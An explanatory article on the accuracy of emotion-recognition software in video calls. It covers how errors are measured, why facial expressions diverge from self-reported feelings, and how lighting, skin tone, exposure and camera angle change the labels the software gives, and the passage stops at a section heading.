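# How reliable is emotion recognition in everyday video calls? Lighting, backgrounds, camera angles and designing for error

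## How software reads emotion from a video call, and what counts as a correct reading

Facial expression recognition software assigns an expression or emotion label to a picture or video of a face. Psychologists use it to score recordings, market researchers use it to test advertisements, and some companies now sell it for video calls. For instance, MorphCast's *Use Case* page on video conferencing advertises a Zoom app that measures an audience's attention, engagement and emotions, shows them to the host on a live dashboard and saves them for later analysis.

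*Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, limits the term "facial expression recognition" to what a face displays. It excludes felt emotion, pain and engagement because nobody can observe them directly. Software has to infer them, usually with help from other signals such as the voice or the situation. Reporting engagement is therefore a stronger claim than reporting a smile, even if both reports are based on the same image.

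### From a frame to a label

A man on an evening video call sits at his kitchen table with a laptop in front of him, a lamp to one side and a bookshelf behind. He is frowning slightly as he listens to a colleague. A recogniser (the whole program, from finding the face to giving the label) processes a frame of this video in a fixed series of steps, each of which depends on something about the picture.

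The program first runs a detector that draws a rectangle around each face in the frame. According to Georgiou and colleagues, the usual choice for everyday pictures is MTCNN, a chain of three small neural networks that also marks five points on the face. Detection works if enough of the face is visible and stands out from its surroundings. If the man leans out of the picture or props his chin on his hand, the detector may find no face, and the program then produces no emotion label.

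The program next aligns the face. It locates landmarks, fixed anatomical points such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the lips. Some systems use five and many use 68. It then rotates, shifts and scales the face until the landmarks sit in standard positions. This corrects adequately for a head tilted towards one shoulder, but it cannot restore a cheek that the man has turned away from the camera. If a shadow makes the program place an eyebrow point too low, on the rim of his glasses, the error carries through to the label.

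The program then cuts out the face and resizes it, typically to a square 112 or 224 pixels wide. Enlarging a face that was 60 pixels wide in the call window to 224 pixels adds no detail.

Feature extraction turns this crop into a list of numbers. Older systems computed hand-designed measures of edges and texture. Current ones use a deep neural network that has learned from labelled examples which patterns help distinguish the labels. The numbers are dependable only for pictures like those the network learned from. Engineers call a difference between the training pictures and those met in use a distribution shift. This happens, for example, when a network trained on studio portraits is given a picture taken from table height in a dim kitchen.

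Last, the program converts the numbers into a score for each possible label and shows the label with the highest score. That score is called the confidence score. *Challenges of Emotion Detection Using Facial Expressions and Emotion Visualisation in Remote Communication* (Ertay, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a working video-call tool of this sort. A JavaScript module located 68 landmarks on each caller's face and returned seven probabilities every second, for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness, surprise and a neutral state. The largest of the seven determined which emoji or background colour the other caller saw. A program with a fixed list like this has to give the man's frown one of the seven labels, and none of them covers concentrating, listening or being halfway through a word. A high confidence score doesn't make the label reliable, since scores can stay high even when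 the picture is bad.

Labels can change from one frame to the next, so recognisers for video usually pool many frames. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a study of 45,231 videos of people's reactions, sampled one frame per second and averaged the readings of facial movement over each video. Averaging cancels out errors that come and go, but not an error that lasts the whole call, such as a lamp's shadow across the brow. It also reduces the effect of brief expressions. A two-second smile scored at 90 out of 100 adds only six points to a 30-second average.

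### Emotion words, movements and scales

Emotion categories are the most familiar output, but a recogniser can also report action units, which are individual visible facial movements in the standard Facial Action Coding System. Unit 4 is a lowered brow, for example, and unit 12 is a lip corner pulled up. The system describes only movement, so naming an emotion requires a separate rule that links movements to emotions. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual rules. Under these rules, anger is a lowered brow, raised upper eyelids, tightened lids and tightened lips, and happiness is raised cheeks and raised lip corners.

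The other common output is a pair of scales, one running from unpleasant to pleasant (valence) and one from calm to excited (arousal). For the man at the kitchen table, the software might output "angry" as a category, "unit 4 present" as an action unit, and slightly unpleasant and rather calm on the scales. He lowered his brow because he was trying to follow an argument, so the action unit could be correct while the category is wrong.

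Two kinds of model produce these outputs. Specialised face models take the aligned crop and return scores for the labels they learned, and some are compact enough to run on the caller's own device. General vision-language models take a picture and a written instruction, and answer in words. A developer can ask such a model whether a person looks confused without first collecting thousands of confused faces. However, Georgiou and colleagues note that results depend on the wording and quality of the prompt, and that machine-written descriptions of expressions may carry cultural bias. Testing is needed to establish how accurate these models now are on real calls.

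### Counting errors

Suppose a tester takes 200 frames from a call, each showing exactly one face, and has people label every frame as happy, neutral or sad. The recogniser then processes the same frames. The counts in this example are invented.

| Label given by people | Recogniser: happy | Recogniser: neutral | Recogniser: sad | No face found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 60 |
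| Neutral | 5 | 75 | 4 | 16 | 100 |
| Sad | 1 | 18 | 9 | 12 | 40 |
| Total | 46 | 101 | 13 | 40 | 200 |

The detection rate is the share of frames in which the software finds a face, here 160 of 200, or 80%. Accuracy on detected faces is the share of those 160 frames that the software labels correctly, here 124 (40 + 75 + 9), or 77.5%. Overall accuracy counts every missed face as a failure, so it is 124 of 200, or 62%. It always equals the detection rate multiplied by accuracy on detected faces (0.80 × 0.775 = 0.62). A vendor who quotes only the 77.5% leaves out the 20% of frames in which the software found no face.

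Recall and precision describe one label at a time. Recall, which some papers call sensitivity, is the share of truly sad frames that the recogniser labels sad, here 9 of 40, or about 23%. Excluding frames where the software missed the face raises recall to 9 of 28, or 32%, so it matters which version a report uses. Precision is the share of "sad" labels that are right, here 9 of 13, or 69%. Precision matters to a host who sees "sad" on the screen, while recall matters to one who hopes the tool will notice everyone who is sad. This tool misses more than three quarters of the sad frames despite its respectable accuracy.

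Neutral frames are so common that a program labelling every detected face "neutral" would be right on 84 of the 160 faces, or 52.5%, without recognising anything.

### Correct by which standard?

All of these figures depend on the left-hand column of the table. Someone labelled 40 frames as sad, and they could have meant at least three different things by it.

The narrowest standard for a correct reading is whether the software identifies the visible facial movement, such as a lowered brow. Trained coders can judge this from the video, and their agreement on individual movements, called action units, approaches .80 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Barrett and colleagues report that software agrees with expert coders more than 90% of the time when faces are well lit, frontal, unobstructed and posed. In a 2017 contest on less constrained pictures, accuracy was below 83%, and a combined measure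 of precision and recall that runs from 0 to 1 was below .65. Barrett and colleagues add that the human coding used to score the software may itself contain errors.

A looser standard counts a reading as correct if it matches what observers think the person feels. Large collections of training pictures mostly get their emotion labels this way, from annotators who look at the face. Annotators disagree about ambiguous faces, and they change their minds when they learn more. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, people judged photographs of actors, sometimes alone and sometimes with the scenario the actor was playing, and their judgements shifted with the scenario. An annotator who sees only a cropped face without sound and a colleague who has heard the last ten minutes of the meeting apply different standards, though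 a test report could describe both as "human raters".

The third standard is self-report, which is what people say they felt. Callers will apply this standard when they see an emotion label next to their own face.

The Melbourne video-call study reports two accuracy figures that are easy to confuse because they use different standards. Ertay and colleagues had 12 people talk in pairs and interrupted them every three minutes to ask how they felt and how they thought their partner felt. The software matched self-report 54.1% of the time. In 73.5% of its errors, or about a third of all readings, it showed "neutral" when the person reported an emotion. The paper also reports that participants identified their partner's feelings correctly about 67% of the time, but it counts an answer as correct if it agreed with the software. Participants could see the software's output on their screens, and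 the study had no condition without that feedback, so the 67% measures how far they went along with the tool.

Some of those participants sat in rather dark rooms or had heavily pixelated video, so it is unclear whether the 54.1% reflects poor image quality or a problem that better video would not fix.

### Why a perfect picture does not settle what someone feels

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, come close to separating the two. They seated Korean adults alone in front of a laptop, about 50 cm from the screen, and showed them clips chosen to produce joy, anxiety, sadness or no particular emotion. A webcam recorded their faces at 30 frames per second. Commercial software scored the recordings, and participants later rated what they had felt. The analysis covered 148 people.

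On still frames, the software and an experienced human rater agreed almost perfectly about joyful expressions (.94, where 1 is perfect) and moderately about the rest (around .70). Expressions matched reported feelings much less closely, with correlations of .43 for joy, .28 for anxiety and .14 for sadness, the last too weak to distinguish from chance. People reported feeling sad during the sad clips, with a median rating of 7.3 out of 9, but the median score for negative expression was almost the same as for neutral clips (0.18 against 0.17 on the study's logarithmic scale).

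Before the analysis, the researchers also removed seven people whose readings were abnormally high. Manual checks showed that the software had scored eyebrow shapes or make-up as sadness, naturally large eyes as fear, and resting lip shapes as disgust. In a live call, no one screens out people whose faces the software misreads in this way.

The viewers in this study were watching passively, not talking to anyone, and the link may be weaker or stronger in conversation. Results from other studies vary. *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor*, on a computer tutoring system, reports 75.6% agreement between expression software and learners' self-reports after grouping similar emotions, with 84% for happiness and 7% for surprise. Agreement tends to be highest for happiness. An overall percentage is a poor guide to how well software reads the emotions a call host might most want to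 know about.

The broadest evidence is the review by Barrett and colleagues, which covered more than 1,000 published findings according to Child Emotion Lab's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report* (2019). They argue that for a scowl to reveal anger, people would have to scowl reliably when angry and rarely when not, across situations and cultures. They cite a pooled analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 participants, in which the expected facial expression appeared in about 22% of emotional events, ranging from 11% to 35% depending on the emotion. The average correlation between the strength of the expression and the measure of emotion was .31. No overall figure was available for how often the expression appears without the emotion, because most studies do not report it.

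Suppose a recogniser detects every scowl correctly and treats each one as a sign of anger. A caller is angry in 50 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 22% of them, the review's average across emotions. The caller also scowls in 5% of the other 950 moments, while concentrating or squinting at a slide. (All the numbers except the 22% are invented.) The recogniser finds about 59 scowls, but only 11 of them, fewer than one in five, occur when the caller is angry. It also misses 39 of the 50 angry moments. Better lighting or a better camera would not reduce these errors, because the recogniser already detects every scowl correctly.

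Researchers have since disagreed about what the pooled analysis shows. Durán and Fernández-Dols, who published it as *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (2021), found an average co-occurrence of only .13 in studies that measured full expressions with the coding system, and concluded that there was no meaningful association. Witkower, Rule and Tracy reached the opposite conclusion from the same data in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals* (2023). They calculate that the association is up to 50% larger than a typical finding in social psychology, and larger than about three quarters of the pooled results published in social and personality psychology.

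Witkower and colleagues have a good case in terms of psychological theory. Faces carry some information about feelings, and a richer description than six emotion words may recover more of it. The study of 45,231 reaction videos identified 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But a video-call tool has to label one person at one moment, and an effect that is large by the standards of social psychology can be far too small for that, since a correlation of .31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

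Self-report is also an imperfect measure, because people may be unaware of an emotion, lack words for it or prefer not to say. Bodily measures don't solve the problem, since Barrett and colleagues found no measure of the heart, skin or brain that reliably distinguishes one emotion from another. Some researchers who study calls therefore limit their claims to visible expression. *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, for example, uses expression software to measure changes in a face's outward appearance and explicitly does not infer anyone's subjective state from them.

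### From posed portraits to film stills

Even by the observers' standard, accuracy depends heavily on the pictures. The clearest older demonstration is *Automatic Facial Expression Recognition in Standardized and Non-standardized Emotional Expressions* (Küntzler, Höfling and Alpers, 2021), which tested three commercial systems on two sets of images. One set held 1,246 frontal, well-lit laboratory portraits of people posing textbook expressions. The other held 1,387 stills from feature films, with varied lighting, camera positions and ages. For the portraits, the correct answer was the posed expression. For the stills, it was a label that trained coders had confirmed after a computer searched the subtitles for words suggesting emotion. Neither kind of label was based on what the person actually felt.

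| System | Portraits: accuracy on detected faces | Film stills: detection rate | Film stills: accuracy on detected faces | Film stills: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Face API | 81% | 80% | 57% | 45% |
| Face++ | 79% | 99.5% | 32% | 32% |
| FaceReader | 97% | 26% | 31% | 8% |

Küntzler and colleagues calculated accuracy without the missed faces. The last column includes them by multiplying the two columns before it. By that measure, FaceReader, the best of the three on portraits, gets about one in twelve film stills right. This figure is low partly because the researchers followed the advice given for the program and discarded pictures to which it gave a low quality score. Azure also missed faces unevenly, failing to find 11% of the happy faces in the film stills and 27% of the fearful ones, so a count based only on detected faces would make the people on screen look more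 cheerful than they were.

Recall varied widely between emotions. On the film stills, Azure had a recall of .85 for joy but only .03 for fear, and FaceReader identified no fearful faces correctly. All three systems tended towards "neutral". Küntzler and colleagues also noticed a tendency towards "surprise", which they attributed to actors being caught mid-speech with their mouths open. This is a problem for a tool meant to run during conversations.

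The 101 people who rated the same pictures also did worse on the film stills than on the posed pictures, and Azure's overall performance on the stills was close to theirs. The human raters called the disgusted faces in the stills angry more often than disgusted. Some of the drop therefore comes from the faces themselves, which were less exaggerated than the posed ones, but the comparison doesn't show how much is due to expression and how much to lighting or head position.

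The scores come from software versions dating from 2021 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to what a product sold today can do. The size of the gap between the two sets is still a reason to distrust any accuracy figure based only on posed portraits. Even the harder set came from films, where a crew places the lights and chooses the camera angle, unlike a call made from a kitchen table with one lamp and a laptop.

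## Checking the light on the face

On a call, the face gets whatever light is in the room, and the laptop's camera automatically adjusts to it. Either the lighting or the adjustment can alter the picture enough to change the emotion label.

### A bright window and a dim room

Exposure is the amount of light a camera sensor collects for one frame. It depends on the brightness of the scene, the width of the lens opening and how long the sensor collects light. Laptop cameras normally have a fixed lens opening, so their automatic exposure can only change the collection time and the gain, which is how much the camera amplifies the signal afterwards.

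In its simplest form, automatic exposure aims for a medium average brightness across the frame. Suppose the man from the kitchen table takes his next call at noon with a window behind him. The window is far brighter than his face and fills a third of the picture. The camera shortens the exposure to bring the average down, and his face goes dark, although as much light falls on it as before. Some cameras set the exposure for the face instead, but they have to find the face first. *Prioritising quality*, a study of face comparison in forensic work, describes how pixels that are too dark or too bright no longer show the shape of the face.

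In a dim room, the camera collects light for longer, up to a thirtieth of a second at 30 frames per second, and anything that moves in that time blurs. If a face is 15 cm wide and covers 150 pixels, each pixel covers a millimetre, so a nod at 10 cm per second blurs the eyebrows over about three pixels. Microsoft's *Face detection, attributes, and input data*, the documentation for its Azure face service, recommends a shutter speed of 1/60 second or faster for video, but warns that the picture will be darker because each frame collects less light.

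When a longer exposure is not enough, the camera raises the gain, which amplifies random variation along with the picture. Light arrives as separate photons, and a count of N photons varies by roughly the square root of N. If a pixel collects 1,600 photons, the count varies by about 40, or 2.5%. With a sixteenth of the light, it collects 100 photons and the count varies by about 10, or 10%. Gain restores the brightness but leaves the 10% variation as visible noise. A faint crease that darkens the skin by 5% is then hard to make out in a single frame.

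Blur and noise can also push readings in a consistent direction. Jirak, Sciutti and colleagues (2022), in *I am Only Happy When There is Light*, took recordings of 14 people doing tasks with a robot, made altered copies, and ran an expression model on both. Noise and darkening tended to make people look more excited and less pleased, while blur and simulated camera motion made them look calmer and more pleased. Noise and motion changed the readings most. With motion, no participant's excitement readings agreed with the originals above .36, where 1 is perfect agreement. Darkening changed little for most people, though agreement fell to about .1 in the worst case. These figures compare the model with itself, so they don't show that the original readings were right. The shifts still suggest that the same slight frown could look tense in a noisy picture and content in a blurred one.

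### Shadows, and light from the screen

An emotion recogniser works from patches of light and dark in the image, because an ordinary camera does not measure the shape of a face. A crease between the eyebrows appears as a thin dark line. A lamp to one side can cast a shadow from the brow or nose that looks like this line, or hide a real crease by filling it with light.

In *Effect of Illumination on Automatic Expression Recognition*, Stratou, Ghosh and colleagues isolated this effect by scanning real faces in three dimensions and relighting them on a computer. They then tested older expression software on the same face, with the same expression, under nine kinds of light. On 15 neutral faces, light from below changed the score for a lowered brow, the movement that the usual rules link to anger. Light from above or below gave neutral faces nose-wrinkle scores almost as high as those of disgusted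 faces.

Light could also hide a real movement. Under even light, the inner-brow score clearly separated raised eyebrows from a neutral face. With a light below the face or on one side, the two sets of scores were no longer statistically distinguishable. A light on the other side interfered less, but with 15 faces that difference may be chance. A light from above made raised eyebrows easier to tell apart from a neutral face, so no single rule about light direction holds for every movement.

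People also misread faces more often when the light comes from below. *The Effect of Lighting Environment on Facial Expression Perception in Video Teleconferencing* compared 12 combinations of four light directions and three colour temperatures. Viewers rated the caller best on clarity and naturalness when the light came from the front. These ratings record viewers' impressions, so they don't show whether anyone named the expression correctly.

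The screen is a light source too, and its brightness and colour change with whatever is on it. Williams, Francombe and Murphy (2023), in *Evaluating the Influence of Room Illumination on Camera-Based Physiological Measurements*, measured the light reaching a viewer from the direction of a 46-inch television 183 cm away. In lux, the standard unit for light falling on a surface, the readings were:

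| Room lighting | Black screen | White screen |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | 192 | 270 |
| Medium | 23 | 93 |
| Off | 0 | 20 |

Changing the screen from black to white quadrupled the light on the face in the medium room and added about 40% in the bright room. A 14-inch laptop at 50 cm fills slightly more of the viewer's field of view than that television did, so it would have a similar effect at the same screen brightness. A caller who switches from a dark code editor to a white document can make the camera readjust its exposure mid-sentence. A blue slide tints the face until the camera's colour correction adjusts. If a laptop on a low table is the only light in the room, it lights the face from below.

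### Why darker skin loses detail sooner

Darker skin reflects less light, so under the same lamp and exposure it produces lower pixel values. In an invented example that ignores the curve cameras apply to dark tones, one face reflects 40% of the light, another reflects 10%, and a crease makes the skin 10% darker on both. On a scale from 0 to 255, the lighter skin might have a value of 120 and its crease 108, a difference of 12 steps. The darker skin would then have a value of 30 and its crease 27, a difference of three. If a bright window makes the camera cut the exposure to a quarter, the difference shrinks to three steps on the lighter face and to less than one on the darker face, where rounding can erase the crease. Noise makes this worse because the darker face also reflects fewer photons to the sensor.

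Direct measurements of expression accuracy by skin tone under controlled light are hard to find, and most of the evidence comes from face recognition software, which identifies people. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics (2022)* used pictures from a real operation with controlled photography, yet facial skin brightness still ranged over most of the scale from 0 to 255. Pairs of pictures in which the skin was too dark or too bright produced more false matches. In *Lights, Camera, Matching (2025)*, choosing well-lit, similarly lit pictures narrowed the accuracy gap between demographic groups by roughly 30 to 58%, so exposure seems to account for a good part of that gap but not all of it.

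Camera-based heart-rate measurement depends on faint colour changes in the skin, so it is a sensitive test of lost detail. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis by Nowara and colleagues in which the average error was 13.6 beats per minute for the darkest skin category, compared with 2.1 to 4.1 for the other categories.

Turning up the exposure for everyone is not a solution. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy (2023)* examined 150 photographs of one African American person. Software rated the skin mostly in the lighter categories because overexposure had left bright highlights on the forehead, nose and cheeks. After colour correction, the ratings moved towards the darker categories. Testers who group callers by how their skin tone looks on video may therefore be grouping them partly by exposure, and should record skin tone separately.

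### Five commercial services on altered portraits

The most detailed figures on brightness, noise and blur come from Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Commercial Emotion-Detection Systems using Realistic Distortions of Facial Image Datasets*. They collected 838 pictures from three laboratory databases, each showing a person posing one of six emotions or a neutral face. They sent the pictures to services from Amazon, Baidu, Face++, Microsoft (Azure) and Affectiva, and took the highest-scoring label as each service's answer.

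They then altered the pictures and ran the test again. They changed the brightness by raising or lowering every pixel value by 25%, 50% or 75%, and added random noise and blur, each at three strengths. They also rotated and cropped the portraits, which concerns camera position more than light. Each cell below gives overall accuracy, with the detection rate in brackets, both in per cent.

| Picture | Amazon | Baidu | Face++ | Azure | Affectiva |
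|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.8 (100) | 95.8 (100) | 81.5 (100) | 84.7 (100) | 67.0 (97.4) |
| 50% darker | 67.5 (100) | 87.2 (99.8) | 65.8 (100) | 80.9 (99.5) | 64.0 (96.4) |
| 75% darker | 30.6 (94.9) | 36.5 (69.2) | 24.2 (77.0) | 9.7 (14.8) | 12.8 (29.5) |
| 50% brighter | 78.0 (100) | 82.6 (90.7) | 71.8 (99.6) | 71.1 (92.4) | 58.1 (90.8) |
| 75% brighter | 45.2 (95.0) | 3.8 (5.6) | 22.4 (53.0) | 0.5 (0.8) | 7.0 (12.2) |
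| Medium noise | 75.7 (100) | 78.5 (100) | 77.8 (100) | 81.2 (100) | 27.3 (93.9) |
| Heavy noise | 52.4 (100) | 54.7 (95.9) | 70.3 (99.2) | 74.2 (99.8) | 5.6 (30.5) |
| Medium blur | 86.0 (100) | 95.0 (100) | 81.9 (100) | 80.3 (100) | 60.5 (95.3) |
| Heavy blur | 83.2 (100) | 52.2 (100) | 75.1 (100) | 41.8 (100) | 33.5 (82.8) |

Affectiva had no neutral label. Its 67.0% on the originals matches its results on the 719 emotional pictures alone, so its column appears to leave out the 119 neutral ones.

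A 25% change in brightness shifted no service's accuracy by more than five percentage points, and slight noise or blur had little effect. Accuracy dropped sharply as the brightness change grew from 50% to 75%. Darkening by 75% cut Amazon's overall accuracy from 86.8% to 30.6% and Baidu's from 95.8% to 36.5%.

Those two falls in accuracy look similar but come from different failures. Amazon was right on about 32% of the faces it detected and Baidu on about 53%, calculated by dividing overall accuracy by the detection rate. The next table breaks down the outcomes for every 100 of the darkest pictures.

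| Service | Right label | Wrong label | No face found | Accuracy on detected faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 30.6 | 64.3 | 5.1 | 32% |
| Baidu | 36.5 | 32.7 | 30.8 | 53% |
| Face++ | 24.2 | 52.8 | 23.0 | 31% |
| Azure | 9.7 | 5.1 | 85.2 | 66% |
| Affectiva | 12.8 | 16.7 | 70.5 | 43% |

Amazon's high detection rate made its service look robust in the dark, but it gave a wrong label to almost two thirds of these pictures, about twice as many as Baidu. For a host watching a live dashboard, a wrong label is worse than a missing one, because the host can see when a label is missing. Azure was the most accurate on the faces it detected, but it was nearly useless because it found only about one face in seven.

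Noise and blur also mostly caused wrong labels. Under heavy blur, four of the five services still found every face, but Azure's accuracy halved and Baidu's nearly did. A detection rate therefore can't be relied on to reveal blur. The services' ranking changed with the type of damage. Baidu was best on the original and darkened images, but when the images were made 75% brighter, it found only about one face in eighteen.

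These numbers don't transfer directly to a live call. Yang and colleagues changed every pixel by the same proportion, but a side light leaves one cheek bright and the other in shadow. They also applied each kind of damage separately, whereas a dim room can cause darkness, noise and blur together. Their blur was even in all directions, unlike the smear from a nod, and the same number of pixels of blur does more harm to a small face in a call window than to a large portrait. The expressions were also posed. Two of the three databases describe their models as European, Mediterranean or Moroccan, so the results provide little evidence about much darker skin.

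The services have also changed, and one no longer offers the labels that the study tested. In June 2022, Microsoft announced in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* that Azure's face service would stop inferring emotional states. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023. Microsoft kept the option of using these capabilities in accessibility products such as Seeing AI, its app for blind people. It cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of emotion, and the difficulty of linking expressions to feelings across uses, regions and groups of people, but it did not cite poor performance in bad light.

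The announcement did discuss lighting in face matching, where Microsoft had found that some errors that first looked like unfairness between demographic groups came from dark or blurred pictures. It acknowledged that such pictures can be concentrated in particular groups. Azure's current documentation lists emotion as retired, but the service still rates face pictures for exposure, blur and noise. Amazon's service still returns emotion labels, but its documentation page, *Emotion*, warns that a label does not establish anyone's internal emotional state and forbids uses that violate the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act.

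### Real rooms

The York study by Williams and colleagues is useful because it used real lights. Twenty employees of an electronics company in Denmark sat in front of the television, in the three levels of room light listed above, and copied 18 facial movements from a film while a camera under the screen recorded them. The researchers ran the recordings through OpenFace 2, a free program that scores action units, and compared its scores with a hand-coded record of the movements in the film.

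The average correlation between the two was .46 in the bright room, .42 in the medium room and .37 with the lights off. Only the difference between bright and dark was statistically reliable. These correlations don't measure accuracy alone, because participants sometimes copied a movement badly or late. But the same people did the same task under each light and did not improve from one attempt to the next, so the decline is probably due to the light.

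This decline is much smaller than the one on Yang and colleagues' darkest pictures, and much of the difference comes from the camera. The York researchers raised its sensitivity setting from 400 to 1,600 and then to 6,400 as the room got darker. At the lowest setting, the faces would have been invisible in the two dimmer rooms. Their test therefore resembles the noisy copies more than the darkened ones. The digitally darkened portraits are closer to the man with the window behind him, whose camera has exposed for the wrong part of the picture. A tester needs to try both conditions, because a recogniser that works in one may fail in the other.

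The York camera also had a larger sensor than a typical webcam, and it kept its shutter at 1/60 second, which prevented noticeable blur. A laptop webcam would probably do worse in the same dark room. Even with the better camera, the software produced no measurement for some dark-room frames at the start of the film, when the screen was black.

Heart-rate readings from the same videos lost far more accuracy. Their average error rose from 3.2 beats per minute in the bright room to 16.1 in the medium room and 23.8 in the dark. A call tool that labels expressions and also estimates "stress" from a camera-based pulse reading needs much better light than one that reports only smiles.

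Williams and colleagues suggest several mitigations:

- For facial movements, keep the room at least as bright as the medium setting, and the same for everyone.
- For facial movements and heart rate together, use the bright setting, with 192 to 270 lux reaching the face and less of it coming from the screen if possible.
- Disregard very fast or faint facial movements, because the software produced flickering, low scores in all three rooms, even when the face appeared not to move.
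- Read heart rate over longer periods, such as once a minute, and not every second.

Disregarding faint movements means missing some expressions on a call, where a slight frown may be all that a face shows. The participants also had mostly light to medium skin, up to 7 on the ten-point Monk scale, so the lux figures may be too low for people with darker skin.

Anyone checking a home set-up can repeat the York light measurement by holding a light meter at the caller's face, pointing it at the laptop, and taking one reading with a white page on the screen and another with a black one. The brightness of the room is a weaker guide than the light on the face. *Low-Cost Human–Machine Interface for Computer Control with Facial Landmark Detection* tested a webcam program that follows the mouth in light from 59 down to 2 lux. The program placed the mouth correctly in a dark room when the face was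 clear. From only four example pictures, the paper concluded that light and focus on the face mattered more than light in the room.

Research on real light from 2025 and 2026 mostly addresses the problem indirectly. *CS3D (2025)* includes live expression tests in good and poor light, and reports that ordinary colour cameras captured facial information poorly in the dim room. Its solution is an event camera, which records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of whole frames, but laptops do not normally have one. *EventFace (2026)* photographed people under side light and three levels of low light, down to near-total darkness. The features a network extracted from the ordinary camera pictures no longer separated one person from another. This was a test of identity, but expression models also depend on the features they can extract from such pictures.

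Newer methods cope better with some of these problems. *Hybrid second-order gradient histogram based global low-rank sparse regression (2025)* tested how well software could identify 38 people from real photographs taken under laboratory lights. In the most extreme light, older methods identified about 29 to 37% of the pictures correctly, and the new one identified 99.3%. Locating facial landmarks also works fairly well. *FGTBT (2026)* reports an average error of 4.47% of the distance between the eyes on a benchmark's photographs with difficult lighting, and 5.02% on blurred ones. If the outer corners of an adult's eyes are 9 cm apart, 4.47% is about 4 mm. That is accurate enough to crop a face, but an error of that size could hide a slightly lowered brow, which may move no further.

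Researchers have been slow to measure directly how lighting affects expression recognition, partly because they have lacked suitable pictures. According to *UIBVFEDPlus-Light*, which offers computer-generated faces under varied light, Multi-PIE is the only one of the main laboratory databases of real expressions that deliberately varies the lighting.

Studies outside the laboratory show that software can miss many faces, but they rarely separate the effect of lighting from other causes. *Audience facial expressions detected by automated face analysis software reflect emotions* covers only part of a concert audience, partly, it reports, because ceiling lamps cast shadows under some listeners' faces. *Inter-subject correlation of audience facial expressions predicts audience engagement during theatrical performances* obtained very few usable faces in early theatre tests. It got good readings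 from the vast majority of the audience once the researchers controlled the lighting, but by then they also controlled the positions of the cameras and seats. *Quantifying the efficacy of an automated facial coding software* filmed parents with head-mounted cameras, and the software found a face only about 25% of the time. Poor light and blur were two of the causes. In other frames, the bigger problem was that the camera captured only part of the face.

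## Checking camera angle, head position and framing

A picture of a head is flat, so the same expression looks different when the head or the camera moves. Three angles describe the head's position: yaw (turning sideways), pitch (tipping up or down) and roll (tilting towards a shoulder). All three are relative to the camera, so someone who sits upright and looks straight ahead still has a large pitch angle if their laptop is low enough.

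### What each angle does to the picture

Roll rotates the face within the picture without changing the distances between features, so the alignment step can undo it once the program has found the face and its landmarks.

Yaw hides part of the face. If the head were an upright cylinder, the visible width of the half turned away from the camera would be 1 − sin(yaw) of its frontal width, or 74% at 15 degrees, 50% at 30 degrees and 29% at 45 degrees. On a real face, the nose blocks some of what remains. A caller who sits 60 cm from a laptop and turns fully towards a second monitor 50 cm to its side reaches a yaw of about 40 degrees. Most people would turn their head less because they would also move their eyes.

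Yaw also distorts measurements of the parts that stay visible. *JeFaPaTo* (2024), which describes a toolbox for analysing blinks, warns that head rotation affects the eye aspect ratio. This ratio, a common measure of how open an eye is, is the height of the opening divided by its width. An eye 30 mm wide and 10 mm high has a ratio of .33. At a yaw of 40 degrees, its width in the picture shrinks to about 23 mm and the ratio rises to .43, as if the caller had opened their eyes wider.

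Pitch leaves both sides of the face visible but changes the apparent shape of the mouth and brows. *Angle of Regard* (Kappas, Hess and colleagues, 1994) explains why. The mouth runs roughly horizontally across a curved surface, so its ends appear to curve up when viewed from above and down when viewed from below. The eyebrows sit further forward than the eyes, so the gap between eye and eyebrow appears to narrow from above, as in a frown, and widen from below, as if the person had raised their brows.

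### A laptop below eye level

Suppose the man at the kitchen table has his eyes 25 cm above the laptop's camera and 50 cm away from it horizontally. The camera then looks up at his eyes at an angle of arctan(25/50), or about 27 degrees. If he holds his head level, his face appears at the same pitch as if he had tipped his head back 27 degrees in front of a camera at eye level. If he tips his head 15 degrees forward to look at the screen, the pitch falls to about 12 degrees. If he leans in to 35 cm with his head level, it rises to about 36 degrees. So the pitch can change several times during a call even if nobody moves the laptop.

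Some invented but plausible measurements illustrate how much this matters. If his eyebrow is 20 mm above his eye and 10 mm in front of it, a camera below him at angle p shows a gap of 20 cos(p) + 10 sin(p), or about 22 mm at 27 degrees. From 27 degrees above, the second term is negative and the gap is about 13 mm. If his mouth is 50 mm wide and curves around a surface with a radius of 70 mm, its corners are about 4.6 mm further back than its middle, and from 27 degrees below they appear about 2 mm lower.

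If he lowers his brow by 2 mm in a slight frown, the gap in the picture is just under 21 mm. That is close to the 20 mm of a relaxed brow filmed from the front, so the camera angle almost hides the frown. When his face is at rest, the same angle makes his brows look slightly raised and his lip corners look as if they droop. Averaging over the call doesn't correct either error if the pitch stays constant.

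Sitting close to the camera distorts the face in a different way, because an object's size in the picture is inversely proportional to its distance from the camera. If the tip of the nose is 30 cm from the camera and the ears are 12 cm further back, the nose appears 1.4 times too large compared with the ears. With the nose at 60 cm, the factor is 1.2. Wide lenses make this distortion common because they fit a whole face into the frame at 30 cm.

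A wide lens that keeps straight lines straight also stretches a face near the edge of the picture, by about 15% at 30 degrees from the centre. This affects two people sharing a laptop, as does yaw. Someone who sits 60 cm back and 30 cm to one side, facing straight ahead, has a yaw of 27 degrees relative to the camera. These figures are calculated from geometry, so a tester would still have to measure how much the stretch and yaw change the labels.

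### How people misread a tipped head

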